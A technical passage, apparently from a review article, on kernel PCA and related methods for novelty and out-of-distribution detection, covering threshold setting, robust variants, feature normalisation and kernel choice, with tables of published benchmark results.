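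At ν = 1, every weight has to be 1/n, so the score is again a Parzen density, the same starting point as in kernel PCA. Lowering ν removes bumps from the Parzen sum, beginning with those at the most typical points, because only points near or beyond the boundary are needed to place it. Raising q in kernel PCA instead keeps all the bumps and subtracts squared projections.

The support vector machine usually needs less computation to run, since it evaluates the kernel only at the support vectors, whereas exact kernel PCA uses all n training points. It is also less sensitive to extreme training points. Moving an outlier farther out, perpendicular to the boundary in kernel space, doesn't move the boundary but can greatly change the variance that PCA maximises. However, the support vector machine's parameter ν affects both the shape of the boundary and the number of points outside it. In kernel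 PCA, an operator can change the threshold after training without changing the shape of the model.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest reliable way to set the alarm threshold is to hold out some ordinary data when fitting the mean and the components. With 99 held-out inputs, the residual of a new ordinary input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 residuals are sorted. If the detector raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds the 95th smallest held-out residual, a new ordinary input has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

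The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets. The true rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points with 99 held-out inputs, and by about 0.2 points with 9,999. The calculation no longer holds if ordinary inputs later drift away from the held-out data.

A threshold based on training residuals is easier to compute but too low, because the PCA directions are fitted to minimise those residuals. Each training point pulls the subspace towards itself and so has a smaller residual than a new point typically would. The difference is small when q is far below n and the kernel is wide, but in the narrow-kernel example above the average training residual was more than a hundred times too small.

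Hoffmann and Tan et al. both set the alarm threshold from training residuals. Hoffmann's demonstration code for *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* lets the user choose how many data points to leave outside the boundary, and Tan et al. use the 95th or 99th percentile of the training values. This is adequate for drawing a contour, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% or 1% false-alarm rate on new data.

### Chapel and Friguet's test

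Holding data back to set the alarm threshold leaves fewer points for training. *Anomaly detection with score functions based on the reconstruction error* (Chapel and Friguet, 2014) proposes a statistical test that uses every training point both to fit the model and to set the threshold. *Un test statistique pour la détection d'anomalies basé sur l'erreur de reconstruction* (Friguet and Chapel, 2016) summarises the method and its results.

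Their statistic keeps all the components and omits centring, so there is no q to choose. It is the squared distance from a mapped point to the span of the mapped training points:

τ(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the kernel values between x and the training points, and K is the uncentred kernel matrix. Every training point lies in the span, so its τ is zero and can't help set a threshold. Chapel and Friguet therefore leave each training point out in turn and measure its distance from the span of the others. The leave-one-out value for point i is 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, so one matrix inversion replaces n separate fits. The time this inversion takes grows with n³.

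The p-value of a new input is the fraction of training points whose leave-one-out value is at least as large as the input's τ. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate α.

For the three training points with γ = 1, the leave-one-out values are 0.73 for the middle point and 0.85 for the two end points. The new point at 0.5 has τ = 0.10. All three training values exceed it, so its p-value is 1 and the test accepts it. A threshold based on the ordinary training residuals, which are all zero, would have rejected it. The point at 4 has τ = 1.00 and a p-value of 0.

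Chapel and Friguet call the test uniformly most powerful when novel inputs are spread evenly over the region where ordinary data can occur. This means that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more of them. The best possible test against such inputs is a threshold on the density of the ordinary data, so the result holds only if the residual ranks points in the same order as the density. Chapel and Friguet describe the residual and density thresholds only as "very similar". The result does not cover novel inputs outside the region where ordinary data can occur.

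In their experiments on existing datasets, Friguet and Chapel took one class as ordinary and drew training points from it at random, averaging over 100 repetitions. They compared their test with a one-class support vector machine and with k-LPE, a test based on distances to nearest neighbours. The results for 100 training points, with α = 5% in the last two columns, were:

| Dataset | AUROC, kernel PCA | AUROC, k-LPE | AUROC, one-class SVM | False alarms, kernel PCA | Novel inputs missed, kernel PCA |
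|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 90.5% | 89.8% | 86.8% | 4.7% | 38.8% |
| Diabetes | 74.1% | 74.8% | 67.4% | 5.0% | 85.2% |
| Thyroid | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Mushroom | 99.0% | 98.7% | 84.5% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Sonar | 73.1% | 70.3% | 61.8% | 4.5% | 89.1% |
| USPS digits | 98.0% | 97.1% | 93.5% | 4.8% | 11.9% |

Kernel PCA's false-alarm rates were close to the 5% target on all six datasets, though slightly too high with 50 training points, between 5.2% and 6.1%. On the mushroom data with 500 training points, the nearest-neighbour test raised false alarms on 57% of ordinary inputs, compared with 4.9% for kernel PCA.

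Kernel PCA had a higher AUROC than the support vector machine on every dataset, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret because the 2016 summary gives neither the kernels nor the value of ν, and poor tuning would lower the support vector machine's score. The lead also shrinks with more training data. On the mushroom data it falls from 22 percentage points with 50 training examples to 5 with 500, and on the banana data from 4.5 to 1.

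Friguet and Chapel's method does not require the user to set q, but a Gaussian kernel still needs a γ, so their claim that the method has no parameters to set is only partly true. The leave-one-out calculation cannot correct for a bad γ. If the kernel is very narrow, every leave-one-out value is close to 1, and so is τ for every new input. The false-alarm rate can then stay near its target while the detector loses the ability to tell ordinary inputs from novel ones.

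## Variants for input-space reconstruction, class labels and contaminated data

The standard kernel PCA detector computes its residual in kernel space and does not use class labels. It also works best when the training data contain no outliers. Researchers have proposed changes on all three points.

### The pre-image problem

A residual in kernel space is a single number, so it does not show what is unusual about an input. If the detector could turn the projection back into an image or a set of measurements, an operator could compare it with the input and see where they differ. This requires a pre-image, an input that the kernel's mapping sends exactly to the projection. Usually none exists, because the mapped inputs form a curved surface in kernel space and the projection onto a flat subspace generally does not lie on that surface.

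Some points in the principal subspace have no exact pre-image in input space. In the circle example with eight training points and the kernel (x·y)², the mapping sends the centre of the circle to (0, 0, 0), and the nearest point of the principal subspace is (0.5, 0, 0.5). A pre-image (z₁, z₂) of that point would need z₁² = 0.5, z₂² = 0.5 and z₁z₂ = 0, which is impossible.

*Robust Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Nguyen and De la Torre, 2008) describes Mika and colleagues' usual workaround of searching for the input z whose mapped version is closest to the projection. For the centre of the circle, every point 0.71 from the centre is an equally good answer, and none lies on the training circle. For the point (2, 0), the best answers are (1.58, 0) and (−1.58, 0).

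If we take the answer nearest to the input, the error in the original space is 0.42 for (2, 0) and 0.71 for the centre. The squared residuals in kernel space were 4.5 and 0.5, so the two measures rank these points in opposite orders. A Gaussian kernel avoids some of the ambiguity because it maps different inputs to different points. However, the search for z can still end in different places depending on where it starts, and every new input needs its own search.

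### Kernel autoassociators

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2005), in *A Kernel Autoassociator Approach to Pattern Classification*, replace the search with a map back to the original space, learned once from the training data. In the simpler version, each coordinate of the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the input and the training points:

x̂ = A k(x), with A = XK⁺

Here k(x) lists the kernel values, X has the training points as its columns, and K⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the kernel matrix. This choice of A minimises the squared reconstruction error on the training data. The novelty score is the distance between x and x̂. A second version computes the kernel principal components, then fits a quadratic polynomial to predict each input coordinate from them.

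On a two-dimensional spiral, both versions gave low errors along the spiral and high errors elsewhere. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, gave a single blob of low error with 4 to 40 hidden units.

Zhang and colleagues also tested novelty detection on two small real datasets. One had 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters, which mark where a gene begins and were treated as the novel class. The other had 208 sonar returns, with rocks as the ordinary class and mines as the novel one. With no novel examples in the training data, the kernel autoassociators tended to make slightly fewer errors than autoencoders, Parzen density estimates, self-organising maps and one-class support vector machines, but error rates varied considerably from one split of the data to another. The comparison did not include the kernel-space residual, so we cannot use it to judge whether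 measuring the error in the original space helps.

The simpler version can also miss a novel input surrounded by the training data. If the training points are evenly spaced on a circle around (0, 0) and the kernel is Gaussian, all the kernel values are equal at the centre, so the contributions of the training points cancel and the reconstruction is exactly (0, 0). The error there is therefore zero, as it was for linear PCA. The method does better far from the data, where the kernel values approach zero and the reconstruction tends to (0, 0). The error then keeps growing with distance, while the residual in kernel space levels off.

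With a Gaussian kernel and distinct training points, the formula also reproduces every training point exactly. The training errors are then all zero, so the alarm threshold has to be set using held-out data.

### Collapsing each class to a point

An ordinary dataset often contains several known classes, such as bonsai trees, lemons and vases. Kernel PCA fits one subspace to all of them without using the labels. *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, 2013) uses the labels to find directions in kernel space along which all the training points of a class have the same projection, while different classes have different projections.

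1. Run kernel PCA on all the training data and keep every component with a non-zero eigenvalue.
2. In these coordinates, subtract from each training point the mean of its class.
3. Find the directions along which all these differences are zero. With C classes and linearly independent mapped points, there are C − 1 of them.
4. Project the training data onto these directions, which turns each class into a single point. The score of a new input is the distance from its projection to the nearest class point.

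Five classes with 100 images each give 500 mapped points, which span 499 dimensions after centring. Differences within classes take up 495 of these, leaving four directions that separate the classes.

For example, suppose one class consists of the points 0 and 1 on a line and the other of 3 and 4, with a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1. There is one direction, scaled so that the first class falls at 1 and the second at −1. A new input at 0.5 projects to 1.15, so its score is 0.15. An input at 2, halfway between the classes, projects to 0 and scores 1. An input at 100 also projects to 0 and scores 1, because all its kernel values are practically zero.

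The null space score uses only C − 1 directions inside the span of the training data, so any input that projects onto a class point scores zero, however unusual it is in every other direction. It differs in this from the residual from a principal subspace, which includes the part of a point outside that span.

Bodesheim and colleagues tested the method on photographs from Caltech-256 and from 1,000 ImageNet classes. They drew five or ten known classes at random and treated images of all other classes as novel. For Caltech-256, they repeated this with 50 sets of classes and trained on half the images of each known class. For ImageNet, they used 100 sets of classes and trained on 100 images per known class. They used histograms of small local image patterns as features rather than neural network features.

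These are the median AUROCs with the better of their two kernels, an exponential version of a kernel that measures the overlap between histograms:

| Dataset | Known classes | Null space | Multi-class SVM | Gaussian process, one per class | One-class SVM, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 5 | 72.5% | 63.9% | 65.6% | 63.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 10 | 70.2% | 65.4% | 64.1% | 60.6% |
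| ImageNet | 5 | 68.1% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 66.0% | 60.4% | 57.8% | 57.3% |

The null space method leads in every row, though with an AUROC of 66% it still misses many novel images. Its lead varies with the kernel. With the plain overlap kernel and ten ImageNet classes, it scored 61.7% and the multi-class SVM 59.2%. Bodesheim and colleagues also fixed the main setting of each competing method at 0.1 instead of tuning it, which may have widened the gap.

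When trained on one class at a time, all the methods performed about equally well, which suggests that the advantage comes from modelling several classes together. The experiments did not include the kernel PCA residual, so they do not show how much labels would improve it. Labels may help less with network features, because the classifier has already used the labels to learn those features.

Training time grows with the cube of the number of training points, as in exact kernel PCA. Liu, Lian and colleagues say in *Incremental Kernel Null Space Discriminant Analysis for Novelty Detection* that this makes the method hard to scale up. A threshold is also hard to set because every training point has score zero. Bodesheim and colleagues suggest a value between zero and the smallest distance between two class points. In the example on the line, that distance is 2, but any threshold above 1 would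 accept every distant input.

A mislabelled or damaged training image also lands exactly on its class point, so the training scores can't reveal it.

### How outliers tilt the subspace

PCA has a similar weakness because it maximises a sum of squares. A training point ten times as far from the mean as another counts a hundred times as much, so a single outlier can change the direction of a component.

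In a training set with 50 points at (1, 0), 50 at (−1, 0) and one outlier at (0, 11), the squared deviations from the mean add up to 100 horizontally and about 120 vertically, so the first principal component is vertical. With q = 1, the outlier has residual 0 and all 100 ordinary points have residual 1. The outlier has changed the direction of the subspace so much that it is scored as the least novel point in the data.

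A Gaussian kernel limits this effect because every mapped point has length 1, however far away the original lies. Outliers can still produce components of their own. An isolated outlier has kernel values near zero with all other points, so it adds about 1 to the total variance in a direction that no other point shares. Suppose 1,000 training points have a total variance of 500 in kernel space. If the kept components explain 99% of it, the discarded ones hold at most 5, so if there are ten isolated outliers, the kept components must represent some of them. The detector then gives low residuals to those outliers and to new inputs very close to them.

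One remedy is to fit kernel PCA, discard the training points with the largest residuals, and repeat. Nguyen and De la Torre describe such a procedure by Lu and colleagues. It works when the outliers have large residuals in the first fit. In the example above, it would discard ordinary points and keep the outlier.

### Repairing damaged inputs

Nguyen and De la Torre themselves address a different kind of contamination, in which part of an input is damaged, such as a face with a hand in front of it. The damaged pixels change all the kernel values and therefore the projection, so a reconstruction from that projection inherits the damage. Their method instead looks for an input z that minimises

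E₀(x, z) + C e(z)²

The first term, E₀, measures the difference between z and the damaged input x. The second is the squared kernel PCA residual of z, weighted by the constant C. For damaged pixels, E₀ depends on the sum of d²/(d² + σ²) over all pixels, where d is the difference at one pixel and σ is a scale. No pixel can add more than 1 to this sum, so a few badly damaged pixels cannot dominate the result.

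They trained on 700 photographs of faces and tested on people who were not in the training set, after covering part of each test face with a square of random pixels. The average error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, was as follows when the components kept 80% of the variance:

| Width of the square | No repair | Kernel PCA with the usual workaround | Robust linear PCA | Robust kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
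| 20 pixels | 14.0 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| 30 pixels | 27.7 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| 40 pixels | 40.2 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

Robust linear PCA did better than ordinary kernel PCA here, so handling the contamination well mattered more than using a nonlinear model. Doing both gave the lowest errors.

The method can also fill in missing values in the training data, by alternating between estimating them and refitting the model. On simulated measurements of oil, water and gas flowing through a pipe, with half the values missing, its squared error was 83, compared with 100 for an earlier probabilistic version of kernel PCA.

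Nguyen and De la Torre did not test their method on novelty detection. A good repair could help a detector ignore harmless damage, but it could also erase an unusual patch that is itself the novelty. The method also does not handle training points that are outliers as a whole.

### The L1 norm

*L1 norm based KPCA for novelty detection* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2013) changes the quantity that kernel PCA maximises so that outlying training points have less influence. Ordinary kernel PCA maximises the sum of (φ̃(xᵢ)·v)² over unit vectors v, whereas the L1 version maximises the sum of |φ̃(xᵢ)·v|. A point whose projection is ten times as large as another's therefore counts ten times as much, instead of a hundred times.

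In the example with 100 ordinary points and one outlier, the L1 component tilts only about 6 degrees from the horizontal. The outlier's residual is 10.8, while no ordinary point has a residual above 0.22.

The absolute values make the problem harder, because it no longer reduces to finding eigenvectors. Kim and Klabjan (2017), in *A Simple and Fast Algorithm for L1-norm Kernel PCA*, use the fact that the best v is proportional to a sum of the mapped training points, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Their algorithm starts with a list of signs c, multiplies it by the kernel matrix, takes the signs of the result as the new list, and repeats until the signs stop changing. They prove that it always stops, though possibly at a local optimum. To find the next component, they subtract the first from the data and run the algorithm again.

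They compared several methods on datasets in which the training data included the outliers. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of outliers for a random one. The results with a Gaussian kernel were:

| Dataset | Outliers | Ordinary kernel PCA | Xiao and colleagues | Kim and Klabjan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 21 of 378 | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.529 |
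| Ionosphere | 126 of 351 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.724 |
| BreastW | 239 of 683 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.943 |
| Cardio | 176 of 1,831 | 0.466 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
| Musk | 97 of 3,062 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| MNIST | 700 of 7,603 | 0.364 | not finished | 0.397 |

Only Cardio shows a large gain. Kim and Klabjan's algorithm already scored 0.579 on it with a linear kernel, so the Gaussian kernel added just 0.03. An earlier version of *A Simple and Fast Algorithm for L1-norm Kernel PCA* reports that ordinary kernel PCA captured more of the variation in clean data when the Gaussian kernel was narrow and outliers were few. This is consistent with a single outlier having limited influence under a narrow Gaussian kernel.

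These results are only indirect evidence about the residual, because Kim and Klabjan scored each point by what is essentially Hotelling's T², which can miss very distant points under a Gaussian kernel. A robust subspace should also improve scoring by the residual, since outliers pull the subspace less strongly towards themselves, but the experiments did not measure this.

*KPCA Based Novelty Detection Method Using Maximum Correntropy Criterion* (Li and Xing, 2022) replaces the squared measure with correntropy, a similarity measure with an adjustable width, again to make the detector less sensitive to noise in the training data.

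Robust kernel PCA need not take much more computation than ordinary kernel PCA. On MNIST, Kim and Klabjan's robust algorithm found all the components in 1 minute, while ordinary kernel PCA took 1.8 minutes. The method of Xiao and colleagues, which solves a system of linear equations at every step, had not finished after 24 hours.

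## Normalising feature length and choosing a kernel for network features

A Gaussian kernel of suitable width detects novel points in the plane well, but when Fang and colleagues applied one directly to the features of ImageNet images, their detector did no better than chance. They found effective kernels by analysing a detector that has no principal subspace.

### The nearest-neighbour detector

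Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide every feature vector by its length, which places it on the unit sphere. They then score an input by the Euclidean distance from its vector to the k-th nearest training vector. A large distance marks the input as novel.

This detector can follow any curved region because it assumes nothing about the region's shape, but it has to store and search the whole training set. For ImageNet-1K, Fang and colleagues found that it needed about 20 GiB of storage and took 16 milliseconds per new input, even with a library designed for fast searches.

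They noticed that the search works much worse without the division by length, and asked what this division would mean for kernel PCA. Dividing by length maps each feature vector z to φ(z) = z/‖z‖, and the inner product of two mapped vectors is the cosine of the angle between the originals. The division is therefore equivalent to using a cosine kernel. The kernel space has only as many dimensions as there are features, so one can compute the mapped points directly, without a kernel matrix.

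Fang and colleagues call the resulting detector CoP, for cosine mapping followed by PCA:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length.
2. Fit PCA to the normalised vectors and keep q components.
3. Divide a new input's feature vector by its length, subtract the mean of the normalised training vectors, and compute the residual.

CoP adds one step to the linear detector and takes about 0.035 milliseconds per input. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the extra step lowers the average FPR95 from 84% to 58%.

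### Why length matters

In their 2025 sequel, Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement from normalisation to its effect on centring. PCA subtracts the training mean from the features of every new input. Novel features differ in length from ordinary ones, so their mean lies some way from the training mean. They argue that centring therefore misplaces the novel features and makes their projections misleading. In their CIFAR10 plots, normalisation brings the two means closer together and separates the residuals of novel and ordinary inputs better.

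This explanation is not convincing as it stands, because a detector benefits when novel inputs lie far from the training mean. If the gap between the means extends outside the principal subspace, it adds to the residuals of the novel inputs. Normalisation also shrinks every distance when the original vectors are long, since two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart. A smaller gap between the means is informative only relative to the spread of the ordinary data, which also shrinks.

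A simpler explanation is that the residual grows with the length of the vector. Suppose the training mean lies in the principal subspace. This is roughly true when lengths vary widely, because changes in length move points along directions close to the mean. The linear residual is then ‖z‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between z and the subspace. If CoP uses the same subspace, its residual is sin θ.

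| Input | Length | Angle to subspace | Linear residual | CoP residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 6° | 2.09 | 0.10 |
| Novel, short | 3 | 40° | 1.93 | 0.64 |
| Novel, long | 60 | 3° | 3.14 | 0.05 |

The short novel input points in a very unusual direction, but the linear residual ranks it as less novel than the ordinary input. Normalisation corrects this ranking, but it makes the long novel input harder to detect because only that input's length was unusual.

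One can therefore object that length is evidence of novelty and that CoP discards it. Several detectors use length as their score. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, discuss earlier work in which novel features were typically shorter than ordinary ones, but they show that this does not hold for every network.

The objection is correct that length is informative, but this does not justify keeping it in the linear residual, where a short vector counts as ordinary. If novel features are mostly short, length lowers their scores, and removing it helps. The ImageNet results fit this explanation. On two collections of scene photographs, the linear residual has an AUROC of about 45%, slightly worse than guessing. A better detector might measure direction and length separately and combine them.

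### Evidence from the Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein tested normalisation on a detector that scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, without using a principal subspace. The detector computes a mean feature vector for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

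They compared raw and normalised features on 44 ImageNet classifiers, using five sets of novel images. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 networks. The table gives one network with a typical large gain, the network with the largest gain, and the three exceptions:

| Network | FPR95, raw features | FPR95, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | 26.7% |
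| ResNet50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16, "augreg" training | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Further tests by Müller and Hein point to length as the cause. In SwinV2-B, a transformer image classifier, long features got high novelty scores and short features got low ones, whether the input was ordinary or novel. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the novel features and got worse when they shortened them.

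The same effect explains why the detector missed some very simple images. A black or single-coloured image often activates a network weakly and so produces a short feature vector. On one transformer, the detector's FPR95 was at least 10% on 14 of 17 kinds of synthetic image with raw features, but below 10% on all 17 with normalised features.

Two of the exceptions also fit the explanation. These networks were trained with "augreg", a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths already vary about as little as the detector's Gaussian model predicts, so normalisation had little to correct.

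The result on the standard ResNet50 is harder to dismiss, because Fang and colleagues obtained their main ImageNet results on a network of this type. Müller and Hein also tested a variant that subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes. Normalisation made this variant worse by 8 to 13 percentage points on the three standard ResNets. The two groups' results are compatible, because they used different sets of novel images and may have used differently trained networks. But a gain from normalisation on one ResNet50 may not carry over to another detector or training recipe.

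### Dividing the residual by the length

Guan and colleagues had already corrected the linear residual for length in 2023. Their regularised PCA error, as Fang and colleagues describe it, divides by the length after computing the residual:

e_reg(z) = ‖(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)‖ / ‖z‖

CoP divides first. The order makes no difference if the raw and normalised training features both have mean zero and both methods use the same subspace U. Projection is linear, so dividing a vector by its length divides its projection by the same number:

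‖z − UUᵀz‖ / ‖z‖ = ‖z/‖z‖ − UUᵀ(z/‖z‖)‖

The left side is the regularised error and the right side is the CoP residual. Both equal sin θ.

With real features, the two methods usually fit different subspaces because CoP scales all training vectors to the same length before fitting. Without this scaling, a training vector twice as long as another contributes four times as much to the sum of squares.

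CoP and the regularised error also differ when the training mean is not zero. Suppose the mean is (10, 2) and the principal subspace is horizontal. The points (10, 2), (5, 1) and (1, 0.2) all have the same direction, so CoP gives them the same score. Their regularised errors are 0, 0.20 and 1.77. The regularised error still depends on length here, and the shortest vector scores as the most novel.

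Guan and colleagues found their error too weak to use alone, so they multiplied 1 − e_reg by the score of another detector. Fang and colleagues put the CoP residual into the same formula and compared the average FPR95 on ImageNet:

| Other score | ResNet50, regularised PCA | ResNet50, CoP | MobileNet, regularised PCA | MobileNet, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 62.7% | 62.3% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
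| Energy | 49.5% | 47.0% | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| BATS | 33.2% | 30.3% | 48.9% | 44.3% |
| ReAct | 18.7% | 19.7% | 36.8% | 39.3% |

Energy is the log-sum-exp of the class outputs, and a low value means an unconfident prediction. BATS and ReAct clip extreme feature values before computing a score. CoP has the lower error rate in six of the eight comparisons, but the regularised error does better with ReAct, which gives the best results on both networks. No difference is larger than 5 percentage points, so dividing by length before PCA has at most a modest advantage over dividing afterwards.

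The combined scores also support the objection about length. With ResNet50, CoP and energy each have an average FPR95 of 58%, but their product has 47%. Energy is computed from the class outputs, which depend on the feature vector's length as well as its direction, so multiplying by energy restores some of the length information that normalisation removed. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, because energy also depends on how well the direction matches a class.

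### Is CoP nonlinear?

CoP is a form of kernel PCA because the cosine kernel is positive definite and its mapping φ is nonlinear. Doubling a vector z leaves φ(z) unchanged, but would double it if φ were linear.

CoP can even detect some curved structure. For example, if training vectors of various lengths in three dimensions all lie at 30 degrees to the vertical axis and are spread evenly around it, normalisation places them on a horizontal circle at height 0.87. With q = 2, the CoP residual is the difference between a vector's height after normalisation and 0.87. A vector along the axis has a residual of 0.13, so the detector can distinguish this vector, which passes through the hole of the ring, from the training vectors. In the original space, the region of zero residual is a cone.

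CoP can do this only because the circle lies in a plane. If the training directions follow a path on the sphere that bends in every dimension, no flat subspace fits them closely without also covering directions between them. CoP also fails on the unit circle in the plane, as linear PCA did. Normalisation does not move the training points, gives (2, 0) the same score as the training point (1, 0), and is undefined at the centre.

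The improvement from PCA to CoP is therefore evidence that varying feature lengths make the linear residual less effective at detecting novel inputs. It provides little evidence about whether the directions of ordinary features form a curved region. Testing that requires a kernel that can fit a curved region on the sphere.

### The cosine-Gaussian kernel as a sum of powers

On ImageNet with ResNet50, CoP has an average FPR95 of 58%, slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour detector's 54%. Fang and colleagues therefore applied a Gaussian kernel to the normalised features to add the detector's other component, Euclidean distance on the sphere. They argue that this kernel preserves the useful distances.

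The cosine kernel preserves them too. If c is the cosine of the angle between two unit vectors, their squared distance is 2 − 2c, so either number determines the other. The Gaussian kernel adds something else, which becomes visible when we substitute this distance and expand the exponential:

exp(−2γ(1 − c)) = Σⱼ wⱼ cʲ, where wⱼ = e^(−2γ) (2γ)ʲ / j!

The sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights wⱼ are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean 2γ, so they add up to 1:

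| γ | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.990 |

The degree-0 term is a constant, which centring removes. The degree-1 term is the cosine kernel, which gives CoP. The degree-2 term adds products of pairs of features, like those that let kernel PCA model the unit circle, and higher-degree terms add products of more features.

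At γ = 0.01, the linear (degree 1) term has 99% of the weight that remains after centring, so the detector behaves almost exactly like CoP. At γ = 0.5, the linear term has 58%, and the other 42% belongs to higher-degree terms, which can bend the region. At γ = 5, the average degree is 10 and the linear term has almost no weight.

Normalisation also gives γ a natural scale. The squared distance between two unit vectors is at most 4, whatever the network, so at γ = 0.5 the kernel value never falls below 0.135. The earlier guarantee for very distant inputs therefore no longer applies. A feature vector a thousand times longer than usual gets the same score as one of normal length in the same direction.

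Fang and colleagues approximate this kernel with randomly drawn cosine functions and call the resulting detector CoRP. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet is 48.6%.

### Trials of other kernels

Fang and colleagues also tried polynomial and Laplacian kernels, with and without normalisation. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian one but uses the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates instead of the squared distance. All the results below are averages over four sets of novel images, with ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-1K and randomised approximations of every kernel except the cosine kernel:

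| Kernel | FPR95, raw features | AUROC, raw features | FPR95, normalised features | AUROC, normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 84.41% | 57.46% | 58.40% (CoP) | 83.86% (CoP) |
| Polynomial | 96.91% | 47.22% | 68.01% | 77.95% |
| Laplacian | 94.82% | 50.17% | 62.54% | 80.60% |
| Gaussian | 94.88% | 50.60% | 48.60% (CoRP) | 87.53% (CoRP) |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the cosine kernel is indispensable, but the raw Gaussian and Laplacian kernels seem to have done badly because γ was poorly chosen. On each of the four sets, both kernels score within about one percentage point of random guessing, which gives an FPR95 of 95% and an AUROC of 50%. Ordinary PCA reaches an AUROC of 88% on one of the sets, a collection of textures. Kernel PCA with a wide enough Gaussian kernel ranks inputs almost as linear PCA does, so some γ should bring the Gaussian kernel at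 least close to 88%.

A far too narrow kernel would give chance-level results, because new ordinary inputs would look as unusual as novel ones. This could easily happen if someone used the γ that suits normalised features on raw ones. If the raw vectors have a length of about 20, their squared distances are about 400 times as large, so γ would have to be about 400 times smaller to give similar kernel values.

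Fang and colleagues do not report γ for the unnormalised kernels, and they show how results vary with γ only for the cosine-Gaussian kernel. Without a separate search for γ on raw features, we cannot judge from their trials how well an unnormalised Gaussian kernel would work. The comparison between PCA and CoP is better evidence for normalisation, because neither method has a γ.

On normalised features, the cosine-Gaussian kernel is a weighted sum of powers of the same inner product that a polynomial kernel uses. The inner product alone therefore cannot explain why the polynomial kernel detects novel inputs less well, as Fang and colleagues suggest it does. The difference must come from the weights, the number of components or the quality of the approximation.

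The approximation method probably matters a great deal. On the texture images, the randomised version of the cosine-polynomial kernel has an FPR95 of 59%, compared with 8% for CoP. In the 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues approximate the same kernel with landmark points (selected training examples), and its FPR95 falls to 8%. Its average over all four sets is then 58.42%, almost the same as CoP's. Their cosine-Laplacian kernel also improves with landmarks, to an average of 54.05%, which is better than CoP. This contradicts their statement that neither kernel improves on the cosine kernel alone, although the choice of landmarks may account for some of the gain.

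The 2025 paper also reports an average FPR95 of 38.15% and an AUROC of 35.44% for the plain Gaussian kernel with landmarks, but these two numbers cannot both be right. An FPR95 of 38.15% means that the detector rejects 61.85% of the novel inputs, and each of these looks more unusual than at least 95% of the ordinary inputs. The AUROC must therefore be at least 0.6185 × 0.95, or about 59%. The FPR95 is also identical to the one reported for the cosine-Gaussian kernel with landmarks. Until someone checks these figures, they cannot be used as evidence for or against normalisation.

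### Learned kernels

The appendix to the 2025 paper tests whether training data can set the kernel, so that nobody has to choose it by hand. Fang and colleagues tried three approaches on the ResNet50 features:

- **Selecting random functions.** An optimiser gives weights to the random cosine functions so that images of the same class have high kernel values with one another. To save memory, it used only 10% of the training features. It kept 1,961 functions, while CoRP uses 4,096.
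- **Learning the Gaussian kernel.** A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model built on a kernel, learns to classify the normalised features. Kernel PCA then uses the kernel parameters that this training produced.
- **Training a small autoencoder.** A two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder learn to reproduce the features. The novelty score is the mean squared error of the reconstruction in the original feature space.

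| Method | Dimensions after mapping | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP, chosen by hand | 4,096 | 48.60% | 87.53% |
| Selected random functions | 1,961 | 46.59% | 87.85% |
| Learned Gaussian kernel, random functions | 2,048 | 42.36% | 89.84% |
| Landmarks, Gaussian kernel chosen by hand | 2,048 | 38.15% | 91.02% |
| Landmarks, learned Gaussian kernel | 2,048 | 32.34% | 92.51% |
| Small autoencoder | 2,048 | 60.18% | 82.79% |

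Learning the Gaussian kernel instead of picking it by hand lowers the FPR95 by about 6 percentage points with either approximation, even though the learned version with random functions uses half as many of them as CoRP. The learning procedure uses only ordinary images and their class labels, so it offers a way to choose γ without examples of novel inputs. But it optimises classification rather than novelty detection, and Fang and colleagues tested it on only one network.

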